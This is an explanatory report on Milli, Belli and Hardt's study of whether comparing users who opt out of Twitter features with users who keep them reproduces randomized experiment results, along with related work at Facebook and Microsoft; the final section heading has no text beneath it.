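# "Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms": the Twitter study by Milli, Belli and Hardt

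## What did the study ask, and how could it check the answer?

Many online platforms let users switch off features such as personalized notifications or an algorithmically ranked feed. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) asked whether a researcher can learn what such a feature does by comparing users who keep it with users who switch it off. They tried this on four Twitter features for which they also had randomized experiments to check the results against. The comparison did badly for all four features, and for three it got the direction of the effect wrong.

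Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt were at UC Berkeley, and Luca Belli worked at Twitter. Milli did the work as an intern at Twitter, Hardt was a paid consultant to the company, and Twitter funded the research. These ties matter a little because Twitter routinely ran randomized experiments, and the paper concludes that such experiments are hard to replace. But the study needed a platform's own experiments and its records of who switched what off, so it is difficult to see who else could have done it.

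Milli, Belli and Hardt posted a preprint of the paper in July 2021. Milli presented it that year at "The Neglected Assumptions In Causal Inference", a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The final version (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The main change is in the closing argument about a "Catch-22" between giving users control and studying them this way, which went from two Catch-22s in the preprint to one in the final version.

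### The trouble with A/B tests

Platforms normally learn what a feature does from an A/B test, the industry's name for a randomized experiment. The platform randomly chooses which users get the feature, so the two groups are otherwise alike on average. Any difference in what they do afterwards must come from the feature or from chance, and the effect of chance is small when the groups are large.

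The people in these experiments have rarely agreed to them in any real sense. This became a public issue in 2014, when Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some of the emotional posts from their news feeds, each with a probability of between 10% and 90% depending on the user, and the researchers counted the positive and negative words that the users then wrote. With fewer positive posts in the feed, the share of positive words fell by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the experiment drew a strong reaction. According to the section *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion* of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, critics mainly complained that nobody had consented to anything beyond Facebook's terms of service and that no outside body had given the study a meaningful ethical review.

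The journal responded with a rare notice by its editor-in-chief, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US federal rules on human subjects. Cornell University's review board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Verma was still concerned that Facebook might have collected the data without fully respecting informed consent and the chance to opt out.

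User settings seem to offer a way around all this, because users sort themselves into two groups when they choose whether to keep a feature on. To find out how personalized ads affect revenue, for example, a researcher could compare people who left personalization on with people who turned it off, without the platform manipulating anyone. Milli and colleagues saw this appeal in such an observational study. They also pointed out that a platform that gives users a setting still needs to know what the feature does. It has to choose the default, which most people never change.

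### Confounding, and LaLonde's way of testing for it

People who go into the settings menu may differ from people who don't. Suppose the heaviest Twitter users are the most likely to find the switch and turn a feature off. The group that opted out would then spend more time on the site, with or without the feature. Heavy use is a confounder here because it influences both who has the feature and how much time they spend on the site.

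Researchers deal with confounders by adjusting for covariates, the user characteristics on record, such as the age of an account. For the adjustment to give the effect of the feature, an assumption called unconfoundedness has to hold. Write W for whether a user has the feature, Y(0) for the outcome the user would show without it, and X for the covariates. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, state the assumption as

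W ⊥ Y(0) | X

or in words: among users with the same covariates, knowing who has the feature gives no information about how they would fare without it. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody sees how the people with the feature would have fared without it.

Researchers can, however, test an observational method on a question that an experiment has already answered. This is called a within-study comparison, and it began with a study of job training. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, took a US programme of the 1970s that had admitted disadvantaged workers by lottery and replaced its control group with people from national surveys. In the experiment, the programme had raised the men's yearly earnings by 886 dollars. Compared with one of the survey groups, it seemed to have lowered them by 15,578 dollars, or by 8,067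 after adjustment for age, schooling and race. Methods have improved since. LaLonde asked whether such methods can reproduce an experiment's results, and Imbens and Xu now answer that "sometimes they can".

The Twitter study is in one respect a fairer test than LaLonde's. The men in that survey group had earned about 19,000 dollars in 1975, against about 3,000 for the trainees, and their data came from a different source. At Twitter, self-selection separates the two groups in the observational comparison, but both come from the same pool of users, and the company measures them in the same way over the same period.

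### The design

For each feature, Twitter split a small portion of its users by lot into a treatment group and a control group. The treatment group got the feature by default and could switch it off. The control group never got it, whatever they had chosen in their settings. (So the experiment overrode the choice of anyone in the control group who wanted the feature, which is close to what the critics of A/B tests object to.)

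Milli and colleagues then used data from these users to estimate the feature's effect in two ways. For the experimental estimate, they compared the whole treatment group, including the people who had opted out, with the whole control group. For the observational estimate, they ignored the control group and compared the exposed users, who had kept the feature, with the opted-out users. Only this second comparison would be possible for a setting the platform had never A/B tested.

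The two comparisons have to aim at the same quantity, and this takes some notation. Let Z be 1 for a user in the treatment group and 0 for a user in the control group. W(1) is 1 if the user would keep the feature when given it and 0 if the user would opt out; W(0) is 0 for everyone, since nobody in the control group has the feature. Y(z, w) is the outcome the user would show with assignment z and exposure w. There are two effects of interest:

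ITT = average of Y(1, W(1)) − Y(0, 0), over all users

ATT = average of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), over users with W(1) = 1

The ITT, or intent-to-treat effect, is the effect of being in the treatment group, whether or not the user keeps the feature. The ATT, or average treatment effect on the treated, is the effect on the people who keep it. An observational study without a control group cannot estimate the ITT, so the authors used the ATT as their benchmark.

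An experiment does not give the ATT directly, because the control group contains people who would have opted out if they had had the chance. But chance made the groups, so the share of such people is about the same in both. Call it p. The ITT is then a weighted average over the two kinds of user:

ITT = (1 − p) × ATT + p × (average of Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) over users who opt out)

The last bracket compares an opted-out user in the treatment group with the same user in the control group. Neither has the feature. If the assignment itself does nothing to people, the bracket is zero, and

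ATT = ITT / (1 − p)

which is the ITT divided by the share of the treatment group that stays exposed. The assumption that makes the bracket zero is the exclusion restriction. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, gives the same derivation, along with a warning about the shortcut of comparing people who took a treatment with people who did not: those who decline are unlikely to be a random subset.

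At Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users opted out, so the ATT is at most about 11% larger than the ITT.

### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose 95% of users would keep a feature and 5% would switch it off. Without the feature, the users who would keep it would spend 20 minutes a day on the site, and the others would spend 40. The feature adds 2 minutes a day for those who keep it.

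| Minutes per day | Keepers (95%) | Opt-outs (5%) | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 22 | 40 | 22.9 |
| Control group | 20 | 40 | 21.0 |

The experimenter sees only the last column and the opt-out rate. The ITT is 22.9 − 21.0 = 1.9 minutes, and the ATT is 1.9 / 0.95 = 2 minutes, which is correct. A researcher without the control group sees only the top row, where people with the feature spend 18 fewer minutes than people without it (22 compared with 40), so the feature appears to cut use nearly in half when it actually increases it slightly.

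The reason is a simple identity. Add and subtract the average Y(0) of the exposed users, and the naive difference splits in two:

naive difference = ATT + (average Y(0) of exposed users − average Y(0) of opted-out users)

In the example this is 2 + (20 − 40) = −18. The second term is selection bias, the gap that would exist between the groups if neither had the feature. More data would make the estimate of −18 more precise but would not shrink the bias. Because features usually have small effects while people differ widely in how much they use a site, even a modest gap can outweigh the effect and give the estimate the wrong sign.

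### How far can the benchmark be wrong?

Disagreement with the experimental answer would prove little if that answer were itself unreliable. Its weak point is the exclusion restriction, which Milli and colleagues think is reasonable because users do not know which group they are in. The assumption could still fail if opted-out users in the treatment group had the feature for a while before switching it off, and the experience changed their later behavior. For example, someone annoyed by a run of useless notifications might visit less even after turning them off.

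Suppose this lasting effect is r for the share p of users who opt out. The bracket in the formula for the ITT is then r and not zero, and dividing by 1 − p gives

experimental estimate = ATT + r × p / (1 − p)

The error is 0.11r if 10% of users opt out and 0.01r if 1% do. The naive comparison shifts by the full r in the opposite direction, because the opted-out users make up one whole side of it. If the opted-out users in the example permanently lose 4 minutes a day, the experimental estimate goes from 2 to about 1.8, while the naive one goes from −18 to −14. The experimental estimate would turn negative only if the lasting effect took more than 38 minutes a day from people who spend 40. So for a feature that few people switch off, a breach of the exclusion restriction cannot plausibly explain a large disagreement between the two methods.

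### The four estimators

A researcher with only observational data would go beyond the naive difference, so the study tried four estimators, three of which adjust for covariates. All four use the observed average outcome of the exposed users, but they differ in how they estimate what those users would have done without the feature.

**Difference in group means** is the naive comparison, with no adjustment:

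average Y of exposed users − average Y of opted-out users

**Exact matching** pairs each exposed user i with all the opted-out users who have identical covariates, and takes the average outcome of those matches as the guess:

average over exposed users i of (Yᵢ − average Y of opted-out users with X = Xᵢ)

The method quickly runs out of matches as the number of covariates grows, so Milli and colleagues used only three of their twelve here. All three are yes-or-no: whether the account's tweets are visible only to followers, whether it has a profile picture, and whether it accepts direct messages from anyone. They allow only eight possible combinations, so they describe Twitter users coarsely.

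**Regression adjustment** can take all twelve, including continuous ones such as the number of followers. The researcher fits a linear function f on the opted-out users, predicting their outcomes from their covariates, and then applies it to the exposed users:

average over exposed users i of (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The drawback is that this method relies on a straight-line fit. If some kinds of exposed user have hardly any counterparts among those who opted out, f still gives an estimate for them by extrapolating the line.

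**Inverse probability of treatment weighting** also uses all twelve, but to model who keeps the feature and not what they do on the site. The researcher estimates each user's propensity score e, the probability that someone in the treatment group with those covariates stays exposed, here by logistic regression. Each opted-out user j then gets the weight αⱼ = eⱼ / (1 − eⱼ), and the estimate is

average Y of exposed users − (Σ αⱼYⱼ) / (Σ αⱼ), with both sums over opted-out users

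The weight is the number of exposed users that one opted-out user represents. If 95% of users of a given kind keep the feature, there are 19 exposed users for every one who opted out, so the weight is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If 80% keep it, the weight is 4. After weighting, the opted-out group should resemble the exposed group in its recorded characteristics. A user with a score of 0.999 would get a weight of 999 and could dominate the result, so the authors trimmed the weights at their 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles.

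The printed formula for this estimator omits the weight αⱼ from the sum in the numerator, although the paper describes the estimator as a difference in weighted means. This is almost certainly a misprint, not an error in the analysis. If the invented example has no covariates, every opted-out user has a weight of 19. The correct formula then gives 22 − 40 = −18 again, while the printed one gives 22 − 40/19, or about +20. With so few people opting out, the printed formula would give a positive estimate nearly every time, but the reported weighting estimates are negative.

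Matching, regression and weighting can give different numbers, particularly when few opted-out users resemble the exposed ones, but they all estimate the difference in outcomes between exposed and opted-out users with the same covariates. That difference equals the ATT only under unconfoundedness. Otherwise, it also includes any difference in outcomes that would exist between these users without exposure. Imbens and Xu reanalysed LaLonde's data and found that various modern methods gave similar estimates once each trainee had comparable people in the comparison group, but that this agreement was no evidence that the estimates were causal.

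## What did the four comparisons on Twitter find?

Milli and colleagues made the comparison for Twitter's main feed, a filter and two kinds of notification. Each study covered millions of users, so even the small share who opted out included many people. If 1% opted out, for example, a treatment group of one million would contain 10,000 of them. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large difference from the experimental results.

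### The features and their outcomes

Most push notifications on Twitter had a simple trigger, such as someone liking or retweeting the user's tweet. The study looked at an additional kind, personalized push notifications, which an algorithm chose. These were typically about other people's activity, such as an account tweeting for the first time in a while. The experiment included only users who had ordinary push notifications turned on. Users who opted out stopped receiving the personalized ones. The outcome was the total minutes a user spent on Twitter.

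Personalized email notifications were typically digests of what a user had missed while away. Opting out stopped these emails, and the outcome measured was again total minutes on Twitter. Milli and colleagues supposed that people who found either kind of notification uninteresting were likely to switch it off.

The timeline is the feed of tweets on the home screen. By default, an algorithm selected and ranked its tweets. Users who opted out got a chronological timeline, which showed only tweets from accounts they followed, newest first. Here the researchers measured only time spent on the timeline, in minutes.

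The quality filter hid notifications that a model predicted to be of low quality, such as those about duplicate or automated tweets. According to *Understanding Twitter Quality Filters for Content Strategy* (2016), a post on a US government website, the filter did not hide notifications from accounts that the user followed or had recently interacted with. Users who opted out saw all their notifications. The outcome was the number of times a user blocked an account that they did not follow and that had mentioned them in a tweet. People usually learn of such mentions from notifications, so an effective filter should reduce these blocks.

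### The twelve covariates

Milli and colleagues thought about how opted-out users might differ from the rest, and then looked for recorded traits that would reveal the difference.

The main suspected confounder was being a "power user". Earlier research had found that a small group of active, technically confident people make heavy use of settings. These people would be more likely to switch off the algorithmic timeline, and they would spend more time on Twitter whichever timeline they used. The study used six covariates as signs of a power user: account age, whether the account has a profile picture, whether it is verified, and how many tweets, followers and followed accounts it has.

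Four others record privacy choices: whether the account's tweets are visible only to followers, whether geolocation is on, whether strangers can send direct messages, and whether the user allows personalized ads. Someone who values privacy may be more likely to reject personalization and to hide their tweets. Users who hide their tweets have fewer exchanges with other people, and so less reason to spend time on the site. Privacy settings may be another sign of a power user, since changing them takes some skill and interest.

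The last two covariates are whether Twitter had restricted the account for breaking its rules and whether the user had marked their tweets as containing sensitive media. These seemed most relevant to the quality filter, because people who post low-quality material might be more likely to turn the filter off and less likely to block strangers who also post it.

When choosing the three covariates for exact matching, Milli and colleagues avoided rare traits, such as being verified or restricted, because using them might have left many exposed users without a match.

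None of the twelve variables measures how much a person used Twitter shortly before opting out. The number of tweets comes closest, but it is a lifetime total. Two accounts with 5,000 tweets each look the same even if one stopped tweeting years ago, and a person who reads for two hours a day without ever tweeting looks inactive. Milli and colleagues explain the omission by the lack of a starting date, since a user who never opted out has no "week before opting out" in which to count tweets. The omission matters if time spent on Twitter makes people more likely to opt out, as Horta Ribeiro (2022) argues in *Comments on "Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms"*.

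### The results

Milli and colleagues present the results as bar charts without printing the values. The charts show absolute minutes or blocks per user over a period that they do not disclose "due to the sensitive nature of the measure". They report that the choice of period made little difference. They also think the experiments had run long enough that the novelty of a feature did not appreciably affect the results.

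| Feature | Outcome per user | Range of the chart's axis | Experiment | Observational estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | Minutes on Twitter | −80 to 10 | More time | Less time |
| Email notifications | Minutes on Twitter | −30 to 5 | More time | Less time |
| Timeline | Minutes on the timeline | −150 to 50 | More time | Less time |
| Quality filter | Blocks of strangers | −0.03 to 0 | Fewer blocks | Fewer blocks, overstated 2.5 to 5 times |

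Because the period is secret, nobody outside Twitter can convert these figures into minutes per day. The paper also leaves out how long an average user spent on the site, so readers cannot tell whether 5 or 10 minutes is a large effect. They can still compare the direction and relative size of the estimates for the same feature.

The experiments found that each of the three personalization features increased the time people spent on Twitter. For each feature, all four observational estimates implied a decrease, so all twelve had the wrong sign. The errors also seem to have been large relative to the effects. For instance, the axis in the push notification chart runs from 80 minutes below zero to 10 above, so the experimental estimate can be no more than 10 minutes, while at least one observational estimate was presumably far below zero.

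For the quality filter, the observational estimates correctly showed a reduction in blocks, but only because the selection bias pointed in the same direction as the true effect. The estimates were 2.5 to 5 times the true effect. Since the naive difference is the ATT plus selection bias, the bias was again larger than the effect, at 1.5 to 4 times its size. The effect was also tiny. The axis ends at 0.03 blocks per user, and the largest estimate was about five times the true effect, so the true reduction was at most about 6 blocks per 1,000 users over the undisclosed period.

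The direction of the errors hints at their cause. The naive comparison understated the time gained from personalization. It would have exaggerated that gain if the opted-out group had been mainly privacy-minded people who use Twitter less. For the quality filter, the comparison overstated the effect, which is also the reverse of what would have happened if the people who turned it off had mainly been rule-breakers who seldom block anyone. Of the confounders that Milli and colleagues describe, only heavy use fits the direction of the errors in the three personalization studies. They say they do not know the reason for the error in the filter study, but suggest that people may have turned the filter off after noticing that it was hiding notifications from them. Such people may already have been receiving more junk, and would then have had more strangers to block.

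### Balanced on paper

For the weighting estimator, there is a standard way to check whether the adjustment did its job, which is to measure how far apart the two groups still are on each covariate. The usual measure is the absolute standardized difference:

|mean of exposed users − mean of opted-out users| / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations in the two groups. A common rule of thumb accepts anything below 0.1. If account ages have a standard deviation of four years, say, the average ages may differ by up to about five months. Unlike a significance test, this measure does not depend on the number of users. That is useful at Twitter's scale, where a test would flag even trivial differences.

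The weighted estimates in the four studies were still wrong, even though the adjustment had worked by the usual standard. After weighting, almost all covariates had a standardized mean difference below 0.1.

*Moving towards best practice when using inverse probability of treatment weighting (IPTW)* (Austin and Stuart, 2015), which Milli and colleagues cite for this check, helps to explain how that can happen. Random assignment balances both recorded and unrecorded traits on average, while weighting balances only the covariates in the model. The method therefore assumes that no confounder is missing, which no formal test can confirm. If opted-out users spend twice as long reading tweets as other people with similar accounts, weighting can balance all twelve covariates and leave that difference in place.

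Austin and Stuart also recommend looking beyond averages, for example at the variances of the covariates and at combinations of covariates. Milli and colleagues compared only averages. Two groups can have the same average number of followers while one contains many more very large accounts, so some imbalance in the covariates may have remained. But this is unlikely to explain errors large enough to reverse the sign for three features. A more likely cause is something the covariates did not capture.

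### Who opts out?

Milli and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversed signs. The first is that personalization increases the time most people spend on Twitter, but a minority prefer the site without it and spend more time there after switching it off. In that case, they write, giving users control is "working". The second is that the people who opt out are power users, who would use Twitter heavily with or without personalization. Adjusting for indicators of power use did not correct the estimates, but those indicators are crude, and the researchers say they cannot rule out this explanation.

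To tell the two apart, one would need to know how long the opted-out users would spend on Twitter with personalization, and the experiment can't measure this. In the treatment group they have switched the feature off, and in the control group their counterparts never get it. In the invented example from earlier, users who would opt out spend 40 minutes a day without the feature, and those who keep it spend 22 minutes with it. With the feature, the opted-out users might spend 42 minutes, because they are heavy users in any case, or only 15, because they dislike it so much. The experimenter would see the same numbers either way. Twitter could only have found out by forcing personalization on people who had rejected it, which would defeat the purpose of the setting.

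The two readings are also compatible, since a heavy user may well dislike personalization. But preference can explain the reversal by itself only if personalization greatly reduces the time opted-out users spend on Twitter. If they are not heavy users, they would spend no more time with the feature than everyone else does. In the example, that is at most 22 minutes a day, so the feature would reduce their time by at least 18 minutes while adding 2 for everyone else. Likewise, in the real data, without a difference in underlying use, personalization must reduce the opted-out users' time by at least the whole naive gap. That is conceivable for the timeline, since personalizing it changes most of what a person sees on Twitter. It is much less plausible for an occasional email digest, so heavy use is probably the larger part of the explanation, at least for notifications.

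### The timeline study has a further problem

Because users can switch between the two timelines, Milli and colleagues kept only those who visited Twitter at least once during the period and used a single type of timeline throughout. They do not discuss how this affects the experiment, so the following observation on the design is this report's own.

Both conditions apply after the random assignment, and the feature may affect both. If the algorithmic timeline draws back some people who would otherwise have stayed away, the treatment group keeps those occasional visitors while the control group loses their counterparts. The single-timeline condition probably removes people mainly from the treatment group, since nobody in the control group could get the algorithmic timeline at all. In either case, the two groups that remain are no longer alike on average. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021),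 in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that dropping people in this way can bias an experiment in any direction and by any amount. (Choosing only users with ordinary push notifications switched on does no such harm, because Twitter did that before assigning anyone to a group.)

The bias here is likely downward, because the treatment group would gain light users and lose people who switch between timelines, who are probably active users. The experiment still found more time on the algorithmic timeline, so the sign of its estimate may well be right. However, the paper does not report how many users each condition removed.

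The same conditions may also have distorted the observational comparison. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) describes a timeline experiment that Twitter had been running since 2016. Users could choose the chronological timeline only in the phone apps, and the setting went back to the algorithmic default after a period of inactivity. Belli and Hardt worked on both papers, but Milli and colleagues do not say whether they used the same experiment. If the same rule applied, people who chose the chronological timeline and then became inactive would be returned to the algorithmic one, count as having used both, and be excluded from the study. The remaining opted-out users would disproportionately be regular visitors, who would spend more minutes on the timeline regardless of the algorithm. Some of the reversal for the timeline could therefore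 come from how the researchers chose the sample. The sign also reversed in the two notification studies, which did not select users this way.

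## Why did adjustment fail, and would better data have helped?

Milli and colleagues end their paper by arguing that adjustment will struggle wherever users choose for themselves, a problem they call a "Catch-22". They do not attribute the failure to bad luck with four features or a poor choice of covariates.

### The Catch-22

In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A major reason for giving users control is that people are complicated and nobody has an adequate model of what they want.
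2. Adjustment works only if the researcher accounts for every factor that influences both the user's choice and the outcome.
3. To find all those factors, the researcher needs an adequate model of the user.
4. So the reason for giving users control is also a reason to distrust the adjustment.

They illustrate this with a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. The confounder is the user's preference, which nobody records. It influences whether the user keeps the algorithmic timeline, because people tend to opt out of things that make Twitter worse for them. It also influences how long the user stays, because people stay longer when they enjoy the site.

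But a preference of this kind does not always bias the estimate. The comparison uses opted-out users only to estimate how long the others would stay without the feature. Suppose everyone would spend 20 minutes a day on a chronological timeline. The algorithm raises this to 22 for most people and lowers it to 10 for a few, who switch it off and go back to 20. The naive difference is 22 − 20 = 2, which is the correct effect for those who kept the algorithm, even though people opted out purely because of preference. Bias arises only if the people who dislike the algorithm would also spend more or less time than others on a chronological timeline. This is likely in practice, but the researcher needs to account for only the part of people's preferences that is correlated with how much they would use the site without the feature.

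The opening premise is also debatable. A platform may offer a setting because a regulator requires it, or because people have a right to choose what is in their own feeds, even if the company could predict every choice.

Milli and colleagues concede that the Catch-22 is "not a formal contradiction", but they claim that nobody can make a convincing case for the adjustment without understanding users better than companies commonly do. Hardt went a little further in the abstract for a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, *Challenges For Causal Inference On Digital Platforms*, warning that study designs built on user choice "may be inherently difficult to deconfound".

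The paper exempts two designs that deal with confounding in another way. In an instrumental-variable design, something unrelated to users' preferences makes some users more or less likely to use the feature, as the lottery did in Twitter's experiments. In a regression-discontinuity design, a cutoff decides who gets the feature. If Twitter had given a filter only to accounts with at least 1,000 followers, a researcher could have compared accounts just above and just below that number. Both designs avoid the Catch-22 because they do not depend on the user's free choice. *Causal Inference out of Control* (2024) sets out conditions for learning the effect of a platform's actions without randomizing them.

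### Would matching on past activity have fixed it?

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who does observational studies of online platforms, discussed the paper with Milli by email and published his criticism in March 2022. He thinks a flaw in the method explains the results. People have to log in to opt out, so opting out depends on time spent on Twitter, which was also the outcome in most of the studies. He mistakenly describes the observational comparison as one between exposed users and the control group, but his objection applies at least as well to the actual comparison, between exposed users and those who had opted out. The same explanation could also apply to the quality filter, since people who spend more time on the site have more occasions to block a stranger.

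His remedy is to split each opted-out user's history at the opt-out, then look for people who never opted out but were about as active as that user in the earlier period.

Milli and colleagues left out recent activity because users who did not opt out have no opt-out date to count back from. A researcher can assign them one, though this makes the study more work. For someone who opted out on 10 March, the researcher can find people who still had the feature that day and had spent about as much time on Twitter in the previous four weeks, then compare what they all do after 10 March. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare patients who start a drug with patients who never do.

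There is a more serious difficulty, which is that this comparison may not measure the ATT. Before the opt-out, both groups have the feature. Matching therefore pairs people who use Twitter equally *with* it, while the ATT needs people who would use Twitter equally *without* it. Take the opted-out users of the invented example, with their 40 minutes a day without the feature and either 42 or 15 with it:

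- If they spent 42 minutes before opting out, their matches are keepers who also spend 42. Afterwards the comparison is 42 against 40, a gain of 2 minutes, which is correct.
- If they spent 15, their matches go on spending 15 while they themselves rise to 40. The feature then appears to cost 25 minutes a day. That is its true effect on the people who rejected it, but it has the wrong sign for the people who kept it.

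So Horta Ribeiro's remedy works if opted-out users are simply heavy users, but it can fail badly if they opted out because the feature kept them away from Twitter. Twitter's records from before the opt-out would at least have helped distinguish these explanations.

Measuring everyone's activity before the feature's launch would avoid the problem, because nobody had the feature then, but the study would have to exclude everyone who joined later. If the feature launched long ago, the records may also be too old to be useful.

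Neither Horta Ribeiro nor Milli and colleagues report an estimate for Twitter that adjusts for recent activity, so it is unclear how much of the error that adjustment would have removed.

### Can adjustment work when choices are unpredictable?

Horta Ribeiro also disputed the Catch-22. In their abstract for the 2021 workshop, Milli and colleagues had written that platforms give users control because there is "no adequate model for predicting user behavior", and that causal inference needs such a model. He replied with a simulation in which the adjustment works even though choices are almost impossible to predict.

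Each simulated user has a single trait, Z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Users choose the feature if Z plus some random noise is at least zero. The outcome depends on Z, further noise and the feature, which adds 0.5. Horta Ribeiro varied α, the amount of noise in the choice, from 0.01 to 10. Z predicts the choice almost perfectly when α is 0.01, but when α is 10 it would predict correctly only about 53% of the time, if α is a standard deviation. A linear regression that includes Z recovers the effect of 0.5 in both cases.

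(The formula in his post multiplies Z by the noise in the outcome. If every user gets a fresh draw, Z has no average influence on the outcome, so there is nothing to adjust for. Adding the noise to Z makes it a real confounder, and his conclusion still holds.)

In that corrected version, a researcher who ignored Z would estimate an effect of about 2.1 when α is 0.01 and 0.66 when α is 10. Chance in people's choices makes the estimate more accurate, because it makes the choice more like a lottery.

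The simulation refutes the 2021 wording but not the published version, in which Milli and colleagues say the analysis must account for everything that influences both choice and outcome. In the simulation, only Z influences both, and the regression includes it. Real choices can look unpredictable because they are partly random, which doesn't bias the estimate, or because nobody recorded their causes, which does bias it when those causes also affect the outcome. In the final paper, Milli and colleagues thank Horta Ribeiro for a discussion that helped refine its exposition.

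### What richer records achieved at Facebook

Whether companies can record enough of those causes is an empirical question, and two older studies at Facebook point in different directions.

Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, asked how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing that a friend has shared it. Facebook had randomly withheld some of these posts from people's feeds. People who saw the friend's post shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% for people whose feeds withheld it. Seeing the post made people 6.8 times as likely to share the link.

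The naive comparison gave a figure of 28.5 times, which overstates the effect by 320%. Friends tend to have similar interests, so someone whose friend shares an article is more likely than a random person to find and share it anyway. Adjusting for age, gender, number of friends and general activity on Facebook only lowered the estimate to 20. Eckles and Bakshy (2021, *Journal of the American Statistical Association*) then added how often each person had shared links to the same website in the previous six months. This lowered the estimate to 8.8 and removed 91% of the original bias. Adding past sharing from 3,703 other websites lowered it to 7.4 and removed more than 97% of the bias in total.

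Twitter's twelve covariates look much more like the set that left the estimate at 20. For a study of time on Twitter, the counterpart of past sharing from the same website would be past time on Twitter. But there are two reasons not to expect adjusting for it to work as well. First, what people saw in the Facebook study depended on what their friends shared, not on a setting they had chosen themselves. Second, even the best adjustment removed little bias for the websites that were least popular before the experiment, because hardly anyone had a record of sharing from them. Researchers would face the same problem with a feature that affects a new kind of behavior.

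Results for advertising were much worse. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analyzed 663 experiments with Facebook ads. They ignored the control groups and compared people who saw an ad with people in the same target audience who did not. They had more than 5,000 user characteristics, including up to a month of each person's past behavior on the outcome being measured. They logged most of these characteristics for everyone on the Sunday before each experiment, so finding a common starting date was not a problem.

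Milli, Belli and Hardt's better method was double machine learning, which combines a flexible model of who sees the ad with another of who responds to it. They report lift, the percentage by which an ad raises the rate of some action among the people who see it.

| Action | Experiment (median lift) | Double machine learning (median lift) |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% |
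| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% |

Adjustment improved on the raw comparison in roughly four cases out of five, but the estimates were still far too high. Gordon and colleagues see this as more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook uses constantly updated predictions about the user in the auction that decides which ad to show, and it did not keep the details of each auction. A person who started looking for a sofa yesterday may get sofa ads today, and a record from last Sunday would not show that. In the study, published in *Marketing Science*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) concluded that such methods may not work until platforms log those details.

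This result weakens the Catch-22's link between failed adjustment and the complexity of human preferences. Nobody in these experiments deliberately chose to see or avoid an ad. Users affected their exposure through how much they were online, but Facebook's software did much of the selecting. Adjustment still failed, because the company had not kept the relevant records.

### Opting in at Microsoft

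The closest and most recent comparison is *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026). Microsoft had added a feature to Windows that users could turn on in their settings, and 4.5% of the devices in the observational sample had it on. In December 2022 the company also turned it on for a random selection of devices where it was still off. Young and Dillon could therefore compare users' own choices with random assignment, as in the Twitter study, though here users opted in.

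Heavy users were again more likely to change the settings. Devices with the feature on were used for about 54 hours over two weeks, compared with 38 for the rest. The covariates included hours of use, past patterns of use and technical details of the device, but not past values of the outcomes.

Microsoft disguised the two outcomes before releasing the data. One was a general measure of the device's performance. The raw difference in this measure between devices with and without the feature was 1.21, about six times the experiment's estimate of 0.210. Young and Dillon dropped nearly a third of the devices, mostly ones whose owners were very unlikely to opt in, and tuned their models carefully. Their preferred estimate was then 0.206. Even plain linear regression gave a confidence interval that contained the experimental result, so the Twitter study's simple models were probably not the main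 reason adjustment failed there.

They managed this even though they could barely predict who would opt in. Their best model scored just under 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So Horta Ribeiro's point about prediction also holds outside his simulation.

The other outcome was the one the feature was meant to change. In the experiment, the feature reduced the outcome's probability by 43%. The best observational estimate was a 54% reduction, barely different from the raw comparison. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder. Their covariates, a standard set that Microsoft uses for many analyses, explained almost nothing about this outcome.

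The gap may also exist because the experiment included only people who had not already chosen the feature. If the feature does more for people who seek it out, 54% could be too high for devices in general but about right for the people who opted in. Users would then be choosing what suits them, as in the Catch-22 diagram.

Young and Dillon also ran a standard sensitivity check, which measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to reduce an estimate to zero. For the general measure, it would have to explain only 1.3% of the remaining variation in both the opt-in decision and the outcome. For the targeted outcome, the figure was about 75%. The estimate that matched the experiment therefore looked less robust than the one that missed it. This can happen because the check tests whether there is an effect at all, not whether its estimated size is accurate. The effect on the targeted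 outcome was so large that no plausible confounder could explain all of it, but one could still have distorted the estimate of its size.

### Which part of the Catch-22 survives?

The argument is weakest where it moves from needing "every shared cause" to needing "an adequate model of the user". Eckles and Bakshy did not need to understand why people like certain websites, because a count of past shares captured most of what mattered. Young and Dillon recovered one effect although they could say little about who would opt in. Records of past behavior can stand in for preferences that nobody understands if the records are closely enough related to the outcome and recent enough to reflect what drove the choice.

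Researchers with better records would still have trouble knowing whether those records were good enough. Young and Dillon used the same devices, the same opt-in decision and the same covariates for both outcomes, and only one estimate matched the experiment. Their model fit the other outcome poorly, which was a useful warning, but they could not tell from it how large the error was or in which direction it went. Data on recent use would probably have brought the Twitter estimates closer to the truth, but without a control group, a researcher there likewise could not have known whether they were close enough.

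## What does the study mean for people who audit platforms?

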